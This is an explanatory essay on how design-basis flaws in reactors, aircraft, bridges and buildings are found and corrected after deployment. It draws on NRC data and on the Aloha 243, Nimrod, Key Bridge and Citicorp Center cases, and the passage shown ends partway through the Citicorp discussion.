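# How design-basis flaws are found and corrected after deployment, in engineered systems and in AI

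## What a design basis is and how a flaw gets into it

The design basis of an engineered system is the set of functions it must perform and the range of loads, events and failures its designers meant it to withstand. Regulators approve reactors, aircraft, buildings and bridges based on an argument that they meet their design basis. Sometimes, after years of service, the design basis turns out to be incomplete or wrong, and engineers then have to correct a system that people already depend on. AI systems raise a newer form of this problem because developers release them after tests that cover only some of the ways they can fail.

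For American reactors, the term has a legal definition in rule 10 CFR 50.2 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) quotes the rule, which defines a design basis as information that identifies "the specific functions to be performed by a structure, system, or component" and the values, or ranges of values, chosen as "reference bounds for design". For instance, a cooling pump must deliver a certain flow of water, and must still do so after an earthquake of a certain strength. Under the rule, designers may take such values from accepted "state of the art" practice or derive them by analysing the effects of a postulated accident. Either source can lead to a flaw, because accepted practice may rest on a mistaken belief and a real accident may be worse than the postulated one.

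An applicant for a reactor licence set out the plant's design basis in a safety analysis report. The analysis was usually deterministic, meaning that analysts postulated certain accidents and showed that the plant could cope with each. Probability estimates could supplement this analysis but not replace it. The weakness of this method is that it doesn't cover accidents nobody postulated.

The safety analysis report is one kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A load case is one combination of forces or conditions that the designer checks the system against, such as a gale on a bridge full of stationary lorries. A failure mode is a way in which a system or part stops doing what it should. For example, a valve can stick open or stick shut, and the two failures may have different consequences.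 A retrofit is a change to a system already built or in use, made to correct a flaw or make the system safer.

### Flaws in the basis and faults in the product

A design-basis flaw is a load case, failure mode or assumption that was missing or wrong when the authorities approved the system. As a rough test, a problem lies in the design basis if a new copy, built exactly to the drawings and operated exactly according to the manual, would still have it. This excludes wear, which takes time to appear, and manufacturing faults, which a correctly built copy would not have. It also excludes operator error, which is a departure from the manual, although a manual that is too demanding for operators may itself be a design-basis flaw.

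John Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the loss of a panel from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 to a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error. The accident therefore does not count as a design-basis flaw. An inspector who compares an aircraft with its drawings can catch a badly fitted panel but not a flawed design, because every aircraft built correctly to that design will match the drawings.

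The categories overlap in the records. NRC staff read every event report that US reactor operators filed for 1997 and set aside those that involved only broken equipment, missed tests or poor work control. They classed the remaining 563 reports, about 29 per cent of the total, as "design-basis issues". Operators traced 70 per cent of these at least partly to design errors dating from the plant's original licensing, and often cited faulty procedures or human error as well. The NRC's category also includes plants that had departed from a sound design basis. The 70 per cent therefore indicates that old design errors were common in a closely regulated industry, but it is not a count of wrong design bases.

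### Five ways in

A flaw can enter the basis in at least five ways.

1. The designers recognise a hazard but set it too low. The tsunami that struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was far higher than the wave its designers had provided for.
2. They leave a combination of loads unchecked. In the case of the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, the engineers designed for wind square to the faces and examined the effect of diagonal wind on the finished structure only after the tower was in use.
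3. The system fails in a way that the science of the day does not know, or does not know in that setting. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. According to Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the corners of the aircraft's square windows had concentrated stress and started fractures.
4. They make a wrong assumption about people or about other parts of the system. Boeing counted on the pilots of its 737 MAX to recognise and counter a faulty automatic nose-down command within seconds, and the crews of the two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 did not respond as it had assumed.
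5. The world changes after approval. Cargo ships have outgrown the vessels that the designers of many older bridge piers had in mind.

The Comet is a less clear case of ignorance than its reputation suggests. Metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loading, was a subject of engineering research by 1849, as Downer himself notes, and by the 1870s engineers had documented how various alloys failed. They had missed its effect on the shape of window used in the Comet's pressurised cabin. Flaws called "unknown to science" usually turn out to involve a known phenomenon in a place where nobody expected it to matter.

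Owners can also introduce flaws when they modify a system. In the late 1980s, NRC inspectors found that reactor operators were modifying plants without a complete or accurate understanding of the design basis. In 1997, modifications were among the causes of 14 per cent of the reported issues.

A more careful designer could have blocked some of these routes more easily than others. For example, anyone with the drawings can recalculate a wind load, but a designer cannot look up the dimensions of a ship that has not been built yet. People disagree about how many flaws care cannot prevent, and the disagreement is easiest to follow through one accident.

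### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu had reached 24,000 feet when it lost about 18 feet of skin and structure from its upper cabin. The decompression swept a flight attendant to her death. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people on board, including the pilots, survived, eight of them with serious injuries.

Downer explains that the designers planned for ruptures by dividing the metal skin into panels ten inches square with strips called tear straps. A crack that reached a strap would change direction, the skin would flap open around a single panel, and the air would escape without endangering the rest of the fuselage. For extra security, they allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, the most damage they thought a broken engine blade could do. Boeing tested the idea by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and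 the skin flapped as predicted. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-200* explains how the aircraft came apart along a joint between skin panels. On early 737s the panels overlapped by about three inches, and an adhesive, rather than the three rows of rivets, was meant to carry the pressure load across the joint. The adhesive had to stay at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before assembly, and condensation or early curing left some joints weakly bonded and some stretches not bonded at all. Moisture got into the gaps, corroded the metal and forced more of the bond apart, which shifted the load to the rivets. The recess for each rivet head went through the full thickness of the upper skin and left a knife edge around the hole. Small cracks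 started at many neighbouring holes, a condition engineers call multiple site damage, and these cracks can suddenly link up into one long one.

Engineers already knew of multiple site damage but believed that such a crack could not grow from imperceptible to 40 inches between two routine inspections. On flight 243, the linked cracks exceeded that length and the tear straps did not stop them. The fatigue test had given no warning of this. It used a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, had operated in Hawaii's salt air and had failing joints. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than the design-life goal of 75,000 implied by the test figures but far fewer than the 150,000 cycles the test section had survived.

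This error in the safety case also removed one of the inspections that might have exposed it. When the industry drew up an extra inspection programme for ageing airliners, it left out any structure whose failure would be obvious. That excluded the thin fuselage skin, because everyone expected it to flap when it failed.

### The epistemic accident

Downer calls this kind of accident an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a technological assumption proves wrong, although people had reasonable and logical grounds for holding it beforehand. He argues that engineers cannot reproduce the world in a laboratory, so they have to choose which variables to include, and they rely on the theory they are testing to make that choice. Boeing's engineers worked from the theory that pressurisation cycles governed fatigue, so they counted cycles and left out age, salt and bad adhesive. A fully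 representative test would have needed decades and hundreds of aircraft. More careful testing based on the same theory would only have produced further reassuring results.

He contrasts the idea with the "normal accident" of the American sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several trivial faults coincide in a complicated system that leaves operators no time to intervene. Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. That exact combination of faults is very unlikely to happen again, and engineers learned very little about valves from it. Epistemic accidents do recur, because every copy of the design rests on the same false belief, and engineers learn a great deal from them. After the first Comet lost in 1954 fell into the sea, investigators could not establish the cause, and a second was lost within three months.

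Downer also expects more epistemic accidents in innovative systems, because there is less service experience with them. He thinks this is why aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials despite the obvious advantages, because switching would have meant losing the benefit of decades of knowledge about how sheet metal ages.

He concedes that a company could therefore escape blame for an ordinary accident by claiming it was an epistemic one, and he offers no rule for telling the two apart.

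### Turner and the warnings that nobody joined up

The British sociologist Barry Turner had come to a different view a generation earlier by reading the reports of public inquiries. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined three disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outside and "decoy" problems that drew attention from the real one. In his model, as Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023) describe it in *Barry Turner*, a disaster begins from a state of normal beliefs and precautions. Events at odds with those beliefs then build up unnoticed, often for years, until some incident reveals them all at once. Turner called this period of build-up incubation. In this model, organisations matter more than individuals, and the last error before the disaster is relatively unimportant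 because so much has already built up.

Much of the Aloha history in the FAA's account seems to illustrate this. Reports of corrosion in the joints began in 1970. Boeing stopped using the glued joint on new aircraft in 1972 and issued a bulletin on inspecting the older ones for corrosion. By 1987 inspections had found fatigue cracks at four locations, and Boeing proposed inspecting all the joints. The FAA required inspections at only two, based on statistics about where cracks were most likely, and it also considered the amount of work involved. The joint that failed a year later was not one of the two. Boeing had also reviewed Aloha's maintenance and noted the "deteriorated condition" of its most heavily used 737s, but it discussed the findings only with the airline, and the FAA's inspector could not get them. On the day of the accident, a passenger saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded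 but did not tell the crew.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. Its report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, lists among the contributing factors the FAA's decision not to require inspection of every joint and the lack of any complete fix after the early trouble with the adhesive.

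Downer replies that such signs look like warnings only in retrospect, and that his argument would stand even if Aloha turned out to be a bad example. The second point is fair, but the first is hard to accept in full because the manufacturer had abandoned the joint sixteen years before the accident. A competent inspection could have found the cracks. The FAA notes that the method it had ordered could have detected those along one of the two joints where inspection was compulsory. Finding them might have saved the aircraft without revealing the design flaw, which was that tear straps could fail to stop a rupture. Several tests and the fleet's history had supported the belief that the straps would work, and it took a rupture to overturn it. Aloha is therefore a good example of a reasonable false belief, but a rather poor example of an accident that diligence could not have prevented.

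Turner's evidence has its own weakness. Bills and colleagues quote Perrow's complaint that investigations examine only the systems that failed, and never those with the same characteristics that did not. Investigators of a disaster will nearly always find warnings, but they seldom check whether the same warnings were present in organisations where nothing happened. Turner also did not claim that foresight was always possible. His reasons for missed warnings, as Chris Ansell relays them in *Disaster Incubation*, begin with information that is completely unknown, and also include information that nobody assembled and bad news that never reached senior managers.

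If Turner is right about most flaws, the knowledge needed to find them already exists in maintenance logs, complaints and records held by other people, and paying to collect and connect it will uncover most of them before anyone is hurt. If Downer is right about a substantial share, some flaws will stay hidden until they show up in service, however good the search. It then makes sense to invest in cautious design, careful study of every failure and the ability to correct a whole fleet quickly once the first copy has failed.

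The NRC figures partly support Turner. Reports of design-basis issues rose from 194 in 1995 to 563 in 1997, while the regulator was inspecting designs more closely and questioning operators about them. This scrutiny probably explains the rise, since the plants are unlikely to have become three times worse in two years. Most of the issues were minor, and only 22 per cent of the 449 that the NRC could rank were potentially significant for risk. Yet three of the five events in 1997 that it classed as accident precursors, meaning events that completed part of the path to an accident, involved design-basis issues. The count also excludes flaws that nobody knew how to look for, which are the ones Downer has in mind.

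### What follows discovery

Engineers do much the same tasks however a flaw is found. They confirm that the flaw is real and limit the risk temporarily by restricting use or adding inspections. They then decide on a permanent fix, install it in every affected copy and verify that it works. They also correct the safety case, which is the argument that the system is safe, so that it describes the current system. The order can vary. A regulator may well restrict use before anyone has confirmed a flaw if the flaw is plausible and could kill people.

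Boeing knew by 1972 that the 737's glued joint was unsatisfactory and corrected it on the production line. Aircraft already delivered kept the old joint, and before the flight 243 accident they received only inspections as an interim measure, with no permanent fix. After the accident, the FAA issued a long series of airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect or change an aircraft type. It did not require operators to cut out and replace parts of the joint until 2002, fourteen years after the accident. The FAA also amended its rule for approving new airliners to require manufacturers to show, through full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking would not occur within the aircraft's design service goal.

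## Searching for flaws in systems already in service

Engineers search for design-basis flaws by auditing designs, periodically reviewing whole safety cases, following up new research and inviting outsiders to check their work. Mishaps and accidents reveal other flaws. In a study of American reactors, NRC staff recorded how operators had found each of the 563 design-basis issues they reported for 1997.

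### How reactor operators found their flaws

In 206 of the reports, the operator did not mention what had led to the discovery. The other 357 divide as follows.

| Route of discovery | Reports | Share of the 357 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, through an operating problem or routine work | 119 | 33% |
| The operator's own review of the design basis | 113 | 32% |
| Follow-up to an NRC notice about a problem seen elsewhere | 70 | 20% |
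| NRC inspectors | 41 | 11% |
| Follow-up to a design problem the industry had identified | 14 | 4% |

NRC staff attributed 63 per cent of these discoveries to the regulator's own efforts. That figure may be generous, because it includes the operators' reviews, which staff counted on the grounds that operators had mostly undertaken them under pressure from the NRC. The 206 reports with no known route of discovery could also change the proportions. Even in this closely inspected industry, a third of the discoveries with a known route happened by luck.

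A design audit works best on errors that a second engineer can catch by redoing the first one's work. In 1997 the NRC began sending teams to recheck the engineering of selected safety systems. The teams found mistakes in the analysis of what happens after a pipe break, when the emergency pumps switch from drawing water from a storage tank to drawing it from the reactor building's sump. They also found wrong estimates of how hot the pump rooms would get. Some engineers had revised a calculation without checking the other calculations that depended on it.

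Auditors need design records to check a plant against, and older plants often lack them. Plants licensed between 1964 and 1974 reported an average of 6.1 issues each in 1997, while those licensed from 1985 onwards reported 3.6. The NRC attributed the difference partly to missing or less rigorous design records at the older plants, and partly to changes in design codes and calculation methods.

An audit can also be reduced to organizing documents. In October 1996 the NRC asked every operator how it kept its plants within their design basis, and NRC staff later reread the answers for 27 sites. Some operators had reviewed their records only to make sure people could find them. Others were collecting the original design data but did not say they would check it. None claimed to have reviewed every safety system. One operator assured the NRC that its plant complied, and inspectors then found problems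 serious enough for enforcement action.

New research and notices about other plants can expose flaws that an audit against the original rules would miss. Most of the 70 discoveries in the third row of the table followed a single 1996 NRC letter about how equipment would behave in accident conditions. One hazard was that water trapped in a closed section of pipe could heat up during an accident, expand and overpressurise the pipe. Engineers at Big Rock Point, a small plant in Michigan, found two vulnerable sections. The plant was designed before piping codes required designers to consider the expansion of trapped fluid, so even a perfect audit against the original code would have passed both sections.

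This route can be very slow. In May 1988 the NRC warned that loose insulation could clog the strainers protecting a reactor's emergency pumps after a pipe break. Over the next nine years it issued ten more notices and bulletins on clogging, and strainers clogged at Sweden's Barsebäck plant during that time. In 2000 the NRC had still not settled the question for pressurised-water reactors, the most common American type. NRC staff noted that the flaws found at four troubled plants in the mid-1990s had typically appeared in earlier notices. The operators had the information but did not see that it applied to them, which fits the pattern Turner described.

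Outsiders sometimes ask a question that insiders have stopped asking, as an engineering student did about the Citicorp Center. This kind of questioning is hard to arrange, because a hired reviewer may accept the client's assumptions along with its documents.

### What a count of flaws measures

Operators reported more than 3,100 design-basis issues between 1985 and 1997, or about 240 a year. The annual count was 155 in 1985 and jumped to 254 in 1988, shortly after the NRC introduced two new kinds of inspection. It had fallen back by 1995, then rose to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997 as the NRC renewed its interest in design.

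Even these numbers are incomplete. Between 1990 and 1993, the NRC carried out 75 inspections of electrical systems and identified 620 design issues. When staff compared those findings with the operators' reports, they concluded that operators had not reported many of the issues. A count of reported flaws therefore depends on how many flaws a plant has, how hard people look and how readily they report what they find.

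Plants that were inspected more also reported more issues. For 1995 to 1997, the NRC found a correlation of 0.73 between the hours its engineers spent inspecting a site and the number of issues the site reported, so inspection hours account statistically for about 54 per cent of the variation in reports. This doesn't prove that inspection produced the reports, because the NRC also sends more inspectors to plants that are already in trouble. The analysts also excluded every site with five or fewer reports, where it matters most whether a low count reflects a good design or a light search. Inspection hours fell in 1997 while reports rose by half, most likely because the letter of October 1996 had prompted operators to search for themselves.

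Twenty plants reported no design-basis issues in 1997. Thirteen of them had received fewer inspection hours than the median plant, which is weak evidence that flaws were missed, since chance alone would put about ten in that group. Stronger evidence comes from NRC teams, which inspected the designs of four of the twenty in depth that year and noted potential issues that they left open for further review. Many of the twenty also had designs similar to those of plants that had reported flaws.

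One partial remedy is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found about half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to notice the same things, and it does not cover flaws that neither team could have recognised, the kind that worried Downer.

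Regulators who judge quality by the number of flaws reported will penalise operators who search for them. In the 1990s the NRC graded each operator's engineering. Most of the plants with many reports in 1997 had previously received good grades, and staff thought that some of these grades reflected light inspection. More thorough inspections led plants to report more flaws. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, for example, reported 21 issues in eight years, 17 of them in 1997, many as a direct result of an in-depth inspection. After a plant reported more flaws, its grade would usually fall, and in some cases the NRC would then increase its oversight, which gave other operators a reason not to look too closely at their own plants.

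The NRC responded by weighting findings by risk so that trivial ones would no longer count. That helps, but its staff warned that extra inspection would also turn up more of the serious findings, so the most heavily inspected plants could still look worst. It would be fairer to grade operators separately on the flaws they introduced or ignored and on old ones they inherited and found themselves.

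### How much the flaws mattered

Many of the reported issues were harmless. At the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut, engineers had assumed that the river water used for cooling would never be colder than 35°F. Staff noticed in February 1996 that it had been colder, and they reported this again in January 1997 because nobody had made the planned correction to the documents. The colder water had no effect on safety.

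NRC staff classed 99 of the issues they ranked, or 22 per cent, as potentially significant. They expected closer study to lower that figure, because they had used a general list of important systems that was too strict for any single plant. However, they had also set aside 114 issues involving earthquakes or fire, because they considered the methods of calculating risk too uncertain. A wrong design basis could do a great deal of harm in those rare and severe conditions, so the 22 per cent could be too high or too low.

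NRC analysts also judge the importance of each serious event by estimating the probability that it could have led to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. They call the event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. For 1997, a computer search picked out 797 reports, engineers narrowed them to 48 that might be significant, and five events qualified as precursors.

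In September 2000 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards read a draft of the study, concluded that design faults revealed by experience contributed only limited risk, and suggested narrowing the reporting rule. The share of design-basis reports that qualified as precursors had fallen from about 8 per cent in 1991 to 0.5 per cent in 1997. NRC staff thought that many of the worst flaws might already have been found, but a large number of minor reports would have lowered the share anyway, and the NRC had also changed its models and selection criteria.

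In 1997, three of the 563 design-basis reports were precursors, against two of the 1,412 other reports, so a design-basis report was nearly four times as likely to be one. Five events are too few to give that ratio much weight, but they do suggest that a regulator that stops collecting minor design reports should be careful about how it decides which ones are minor. The committee's conclusion also covers only the faults that experience had revealed, and experience can take a very long time to reveal a rare one.

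### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a flaw brings down one flight in 10 million, and the fleet makes 1 million flights a year. The chance of a year without a crash is (1 − 1/10,000,000) to the power of 1 million, or about 90 per cent, so the flaw has only about a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash in a year. Over ten years that chance rises to 63 per cent, which leaves a 37 per cent chance of no crashes even though every aircraft has the flaw. It would take about 30 years of flying to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash.

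The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a system with a clean record. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so *n* trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Ten million clean flights support a rate below 3 in 10 million, which is three times the rate of the flaw in the example. To support a rate below 1 in 10 million, the fleet would need 30 million clean flights.

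The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions that matter. Boeing's fatigue test, on a single well-bonded section of fuselage, satisfied neither assumption. For a standby safety system, a year without an emergency may add no trials, because a pump meant for a major pipe break is tested under real conditions only when a pipe breaks. None of the 99 potentially significant flaws of 1997 affected a system when the plant actually needed it. In 86 of them, the equipment had not failed or degraded but might do so under particular conditions. Years of normal operation would have provided little evidence of most of those flaws.

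Waiting for an accident is a poor way to find a flaw that can kill a planeload of people, even though accidents do settle arguments, as flight 243 did for the 737's tear straps. A long clean record is weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

### Periodic reviews and the Nimrod

A periodic safety review is meant to find flaws without waiting for an incident to reveal them. Britain and France, among other countries, require nuclear operators to carry one out about every ten years. The operator compares the plant with modern standards and knowledge, checks its actual condition, and must correct or justify any gaps. The United States relies instead on continuous inspection and on the kind of notices described above. Periodic reviews are well suited to slow changes, such as ageing, rising loads or a hazard that scientists now consider greater, because no single event prompts anyone to reconsider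 them. They depend on reviewers who are willing to find that the original approval was wrong.

The British armed forces attempted something similar for the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet. Regulations of September 2002 required the Ministry of Defence to have safety cases even for aircraft that had been flying for decades. The Nimrod had a completed safety case when XV230, the first to enter RAF service, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

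Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the design flaws to three dates. In about 1969 the manufacturer ran a hot-air duct through a bay next to a fuel tank. In about 1979 its successor added a second hot duct there. In about 1989 the successor fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, and Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel that ignited. The ducts reached 400 degrees, and the bay had no fire-extinguishing system.

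The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did the first two phases and left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot ducts, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer. The ministry's project team then rated H73 "Tolerable". The technology company QinetiQ, which was supposed to be the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

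Somebody had listed and numbered the fatal hazard, but the people responsible then failed to work out how dangerous it was. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This conclusion is stronger than most claims of its kind, which often rely on hindsight, because the hazard was on the list before the accident.

He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Under the 3/*n* rule, even 100,000 flights without such a fire would have supported only the claim that the rate was below 3 in 100,000. Much of the record was also a poor guide to the later risk, because the early years preceded the permanent refuelling equipment and the RAF flew the fleet much harder from the late 1990s, when the aircraft were already old. There was also a direct warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished,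 when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, wrote that people preparing safety cases for old military aircraft dig through decades-old design papers and describe the aircraft as designed, leaving out its age and present condition. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part in preparing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also cited evidence, given to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

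Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that reviewers begin with how people operate the aircraft today rather than reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when it was new. Reviewers should then identify the hazards and decide which need action first. They should also argue that the risks are under control, rather than that the aircraft is safe, because no aircraft is completely safe and a team asked to prove that one is will tend to conclude that it is. For this reason, Haddon-Cave wanted the documents renamed "risk cases". A new name would not have made anyone read the reports, but his proposal to give front-line crews and maintainers a major role might have brought in people with a strong interest in reading them.

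### Checking every bridge of a kind

When one system turns out to have a flaw, investigators can look for the same flaw in others that might share it. On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, and six road workers died (FreightWaves, *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse*). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated why the ship had gone off course, how vulnerable the bridge had been, and which other bridges were similarly vulnerable.

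A method for answering the second question already existed. In 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the standards for American road bridges, published guidance on ship collisions. Engineers estimate how many ships pass in a year, how likely each is to stray off course, how likely a stray ship is to hit the bridge, and how likely the collision is to bring it down. They multiply these estimates together and add up the results for different ships and parts of the bridge to get the expected number of collapses per year, which they compare with a threshold. Automotive Logistics points out that ships had grown larger and traffic to Baltimore had increased since the bridge opened. More traffic means more ships passing the bridge, and a larger ship is more likely to bring it down if it hits, so the expected number of collapses can rise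 above the threshold even if the bridge's structure hasn't changed.

The NTSB (2025) calculated that the Key Bridge's risk of collapse from a ship collision was almost 30 times the threshold for critical or essential bridges. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never done this calculation, according to ENR's *NTSB Says Key Bridge Was Vulnerable to Collapse*. If it had, it would have known before the *Dali* hit the bridge that it needed to protect the piers or reduce the risk in some other way.

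In *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), the NTSB made recommendations to bridge owners and to the federal bodies responsible for highways and waterways. It identified 68 bridges, with 30 owners in 19 states, that were designed before the AASHTO guidance and had no current risk assessment. These bridges are not certain to collapse, as Container News' *NTSB Baltimore bridge risk 30 times above threshold* notes. Some may well turn out to be below the risk threshold, since nobody has done an up-to-date calculation for them. The NTSB asked owners whose bridges are above the threshold to draw up a plan to reduce the risk.

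A search like this is possible because engineers already understand the hazard and can apply one formula to every bridge. It would not find a new way for a bridge to fail, but it costs far less than waiting for the next collision, provided that someone does the calculation. According to WorkBoat's *NTSB says 68 U.S. bridges should be assessed for risk*, AASHTO recommended in 1991 that owners assess their existing bridges. AASHTO later repeated the advice, and Maryland had 33 years in all to follow it.

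## Judging whether a suspected flaw is real

An engineer who suspects a flaw can make two errors. She can act on a false alarm and spend money correcting a sound system, or she can wait when the flaw is real and leave people in danger. Further study makes both errors less likely, but if the flaw is real, people remain exposed to it during the study.

Correcting a flaw that isn't real and ignoring one that is rarely do equal harm. Let *p* be the probability that the flaw is real, *H* the harm that a correction would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the correction. On average, the correction is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm is 100 times the cost, the engineer should act on anything above a 1 per cent chance. An engineer who acts on suspicions that each have a 5 per cent chance of being right may therefore be deciding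 well, even though about 19 in 20 of them will turn out to be wrong.

Delaying a correction to study a suspected flaw also risks harm. Suppose the flaw is real with probability *p*, and a real flaw would cause an accident with a small probability *r* in any one year, doing harm *L*. A study that lasts *t* years then carries an expected harm of about *p* × *r* × *t* × *L*. This harm grows in proportion to the length of the study, so it has no upper limit if the study has no deadline.

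### The Citicorp Center in 1978

The 59-storey Citicorp Center in New York, completed in 1977, stands on a central core and four 114-foot legs, one under the middle of each side rather than at the corners. According to Vardaro's *LeMessurier Stands Tall*, a church on one corner of the site had sold its land on condition that no column passed through its new building. William LeMessurier, the structural engineer, therefore let the tower's corners overhang by 72 feet. He ran V-shaped steel braces, called chevrons, across each face in eight-storey tiers to carry the loads to a column in the middle of the face and down into the leg.

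LeMessurier specified welded joints for the braces. The steel contractor offered the bank a credit of $250,000 to use bolts instead, which take less labour, and the design team agreed. Bolts can be adequate if someone has correctly calculated the force they must hold.

In 1978 a student telephoned LeMessurier to ask about the Citicorp Center tower. According to Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower how failure was averted*, he replied that the legs were ideally placed to resist quartering winds, which blow diagonally at a corner and press on two faces at once. New York's building code required checks only for winds perpendicular to a face. The call made him curious, and he calculated the effect of a diagonal wind on the braces. He found that in each tier the wind stress almost vanished in four braces and nearly doubled in the other four.

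Vardaro also reports that LeMessurier put the increase in stress at 40 per cent. Geometry probably explains the two figures. A wind at 45 degrees to two faces pushes squarely on each with about 71 per cent of its force, so a brace that takes load from both carries about 141 per cent of what it would if the same wind hit one face squarely. If the engineer instead assumes the full wind load on each face, the total is 200 per cent.

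The joints were more worrying than the braces, because the engineers had sized them for a small difference between two large forces. The building's weight squeezes a brace while the wind stretches it, and the bolts have to hold only the excess pull. In an example that Vardaro reproduces, the wind pulls with 2,000 kips (a kip is a thousand pounds of force) and the weight offsets 1,600, leaving 400 kips for four bolts that hold 100 each. LeMessurier concluded that his office should have treated the braces as columns, and under the steel industry's rule for columns, engineers could subtract only three-quarters of the weight, or 1,200 kips. The excess is then 800 kips, which needs eight bolts. If a diagonal wind also raises the pull by 40 per cent, to 2,800 kips, the excess becomes 1,600, four times what the four bolts could hold.

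LeMessurier took his concern to Alan Davenport, who had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel at the University of Western Ontario. Davenport confirmed it and thought the real increase in stress might be even higher. LeMessurier spent the last weekend of July working through the data and concluded that a diagonal wind of 70 miles an hour could bring the building down. Based on New York's weather records, a storm that strong could be expected about once in 16 years. The tower had a tuned mass damper, a 400-ton concrete block that slides on a film of oil to counteract swaying. With the damper working, a storm that could bring the tower down was expected once in 55 years, but a storm could easily cut off the damper's electricity. Over ten years, the chance of such a storm was 48 per cent without the damper and 17 per cent with it.

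He told the bank on 2 August. Welders then fixed steel plates, two inches thick and six feet long, over more than 200 joints, starting with the most vulnerable. They worked in secret at night, and the bank's staff used the offices by day, according to *Blown Away*, a post by an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team also installed strain gauges on the steel and emergency generators for the damper, and hired forecasters to report on the wind four times a day. The Red Cross and city officials prepared to evacuate everyone within ten blocks. The repairs were still unfinished on 1 September, when Hurricane Ella was heading up the coast with winds of 125 miles an hour, but the storm veered out to sea. The welders finished in October.

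The public knew almost none of this. A vice-president of the bank told reporters that the building was in no danger, and LeMessurier told a trade magazine that the extra bracing only added to a structure that was already strong enough. He later defended such statements as "white lies". A newspaper strike began just as a *New York Times* reporter was trying to reach him, and the full story did not become public until Joe Morgenstern told it in *The New Yorker* in May 1995.

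### Was it a false alarm?

Forty years later, four NIST engineers returned to the question in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019). They did not have the original wind-tunnel data, so they used Tokyo Polytechnic University's measurements of a model tower with similar proportions. Pressure sensors all over the model had taken 1,000 readings a second for 30 seconds. The engineers applied these pressures to a computer model of a building like the Citicorp Center and calculated the forces in its steel at each instant. They compared winds from two directions at the same speed, 44.6 metres a second (about 100 miles an hour).

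| Peak value | Wind square to a face | Diagonal wind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment along the wind (giganewton-metres) | 5.35 | 4.31 | −19% |
| Overturning moment across the wind (giganewton-metres) | 6.01 | 2.90 | −52% |
| Force in the most heavily loaded leg (meganewtons) | 104 | 73.7 | −29% |
| Share of strength used in the chevron braces | 72–82% | 53–61% | about a quarter lower |

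An overturning moment is a force multiplied by the length of its lever arm, and it measures how strongly the wind tends to topple the tower. The moment across the wind arises because air flowing past the building breaks into swirls that make the building vibrate from side to side. These vibrations were strongest when the wind blew square to a face, so diagonal winds put less load on the legs and braces, as well as on the tower as a whole.

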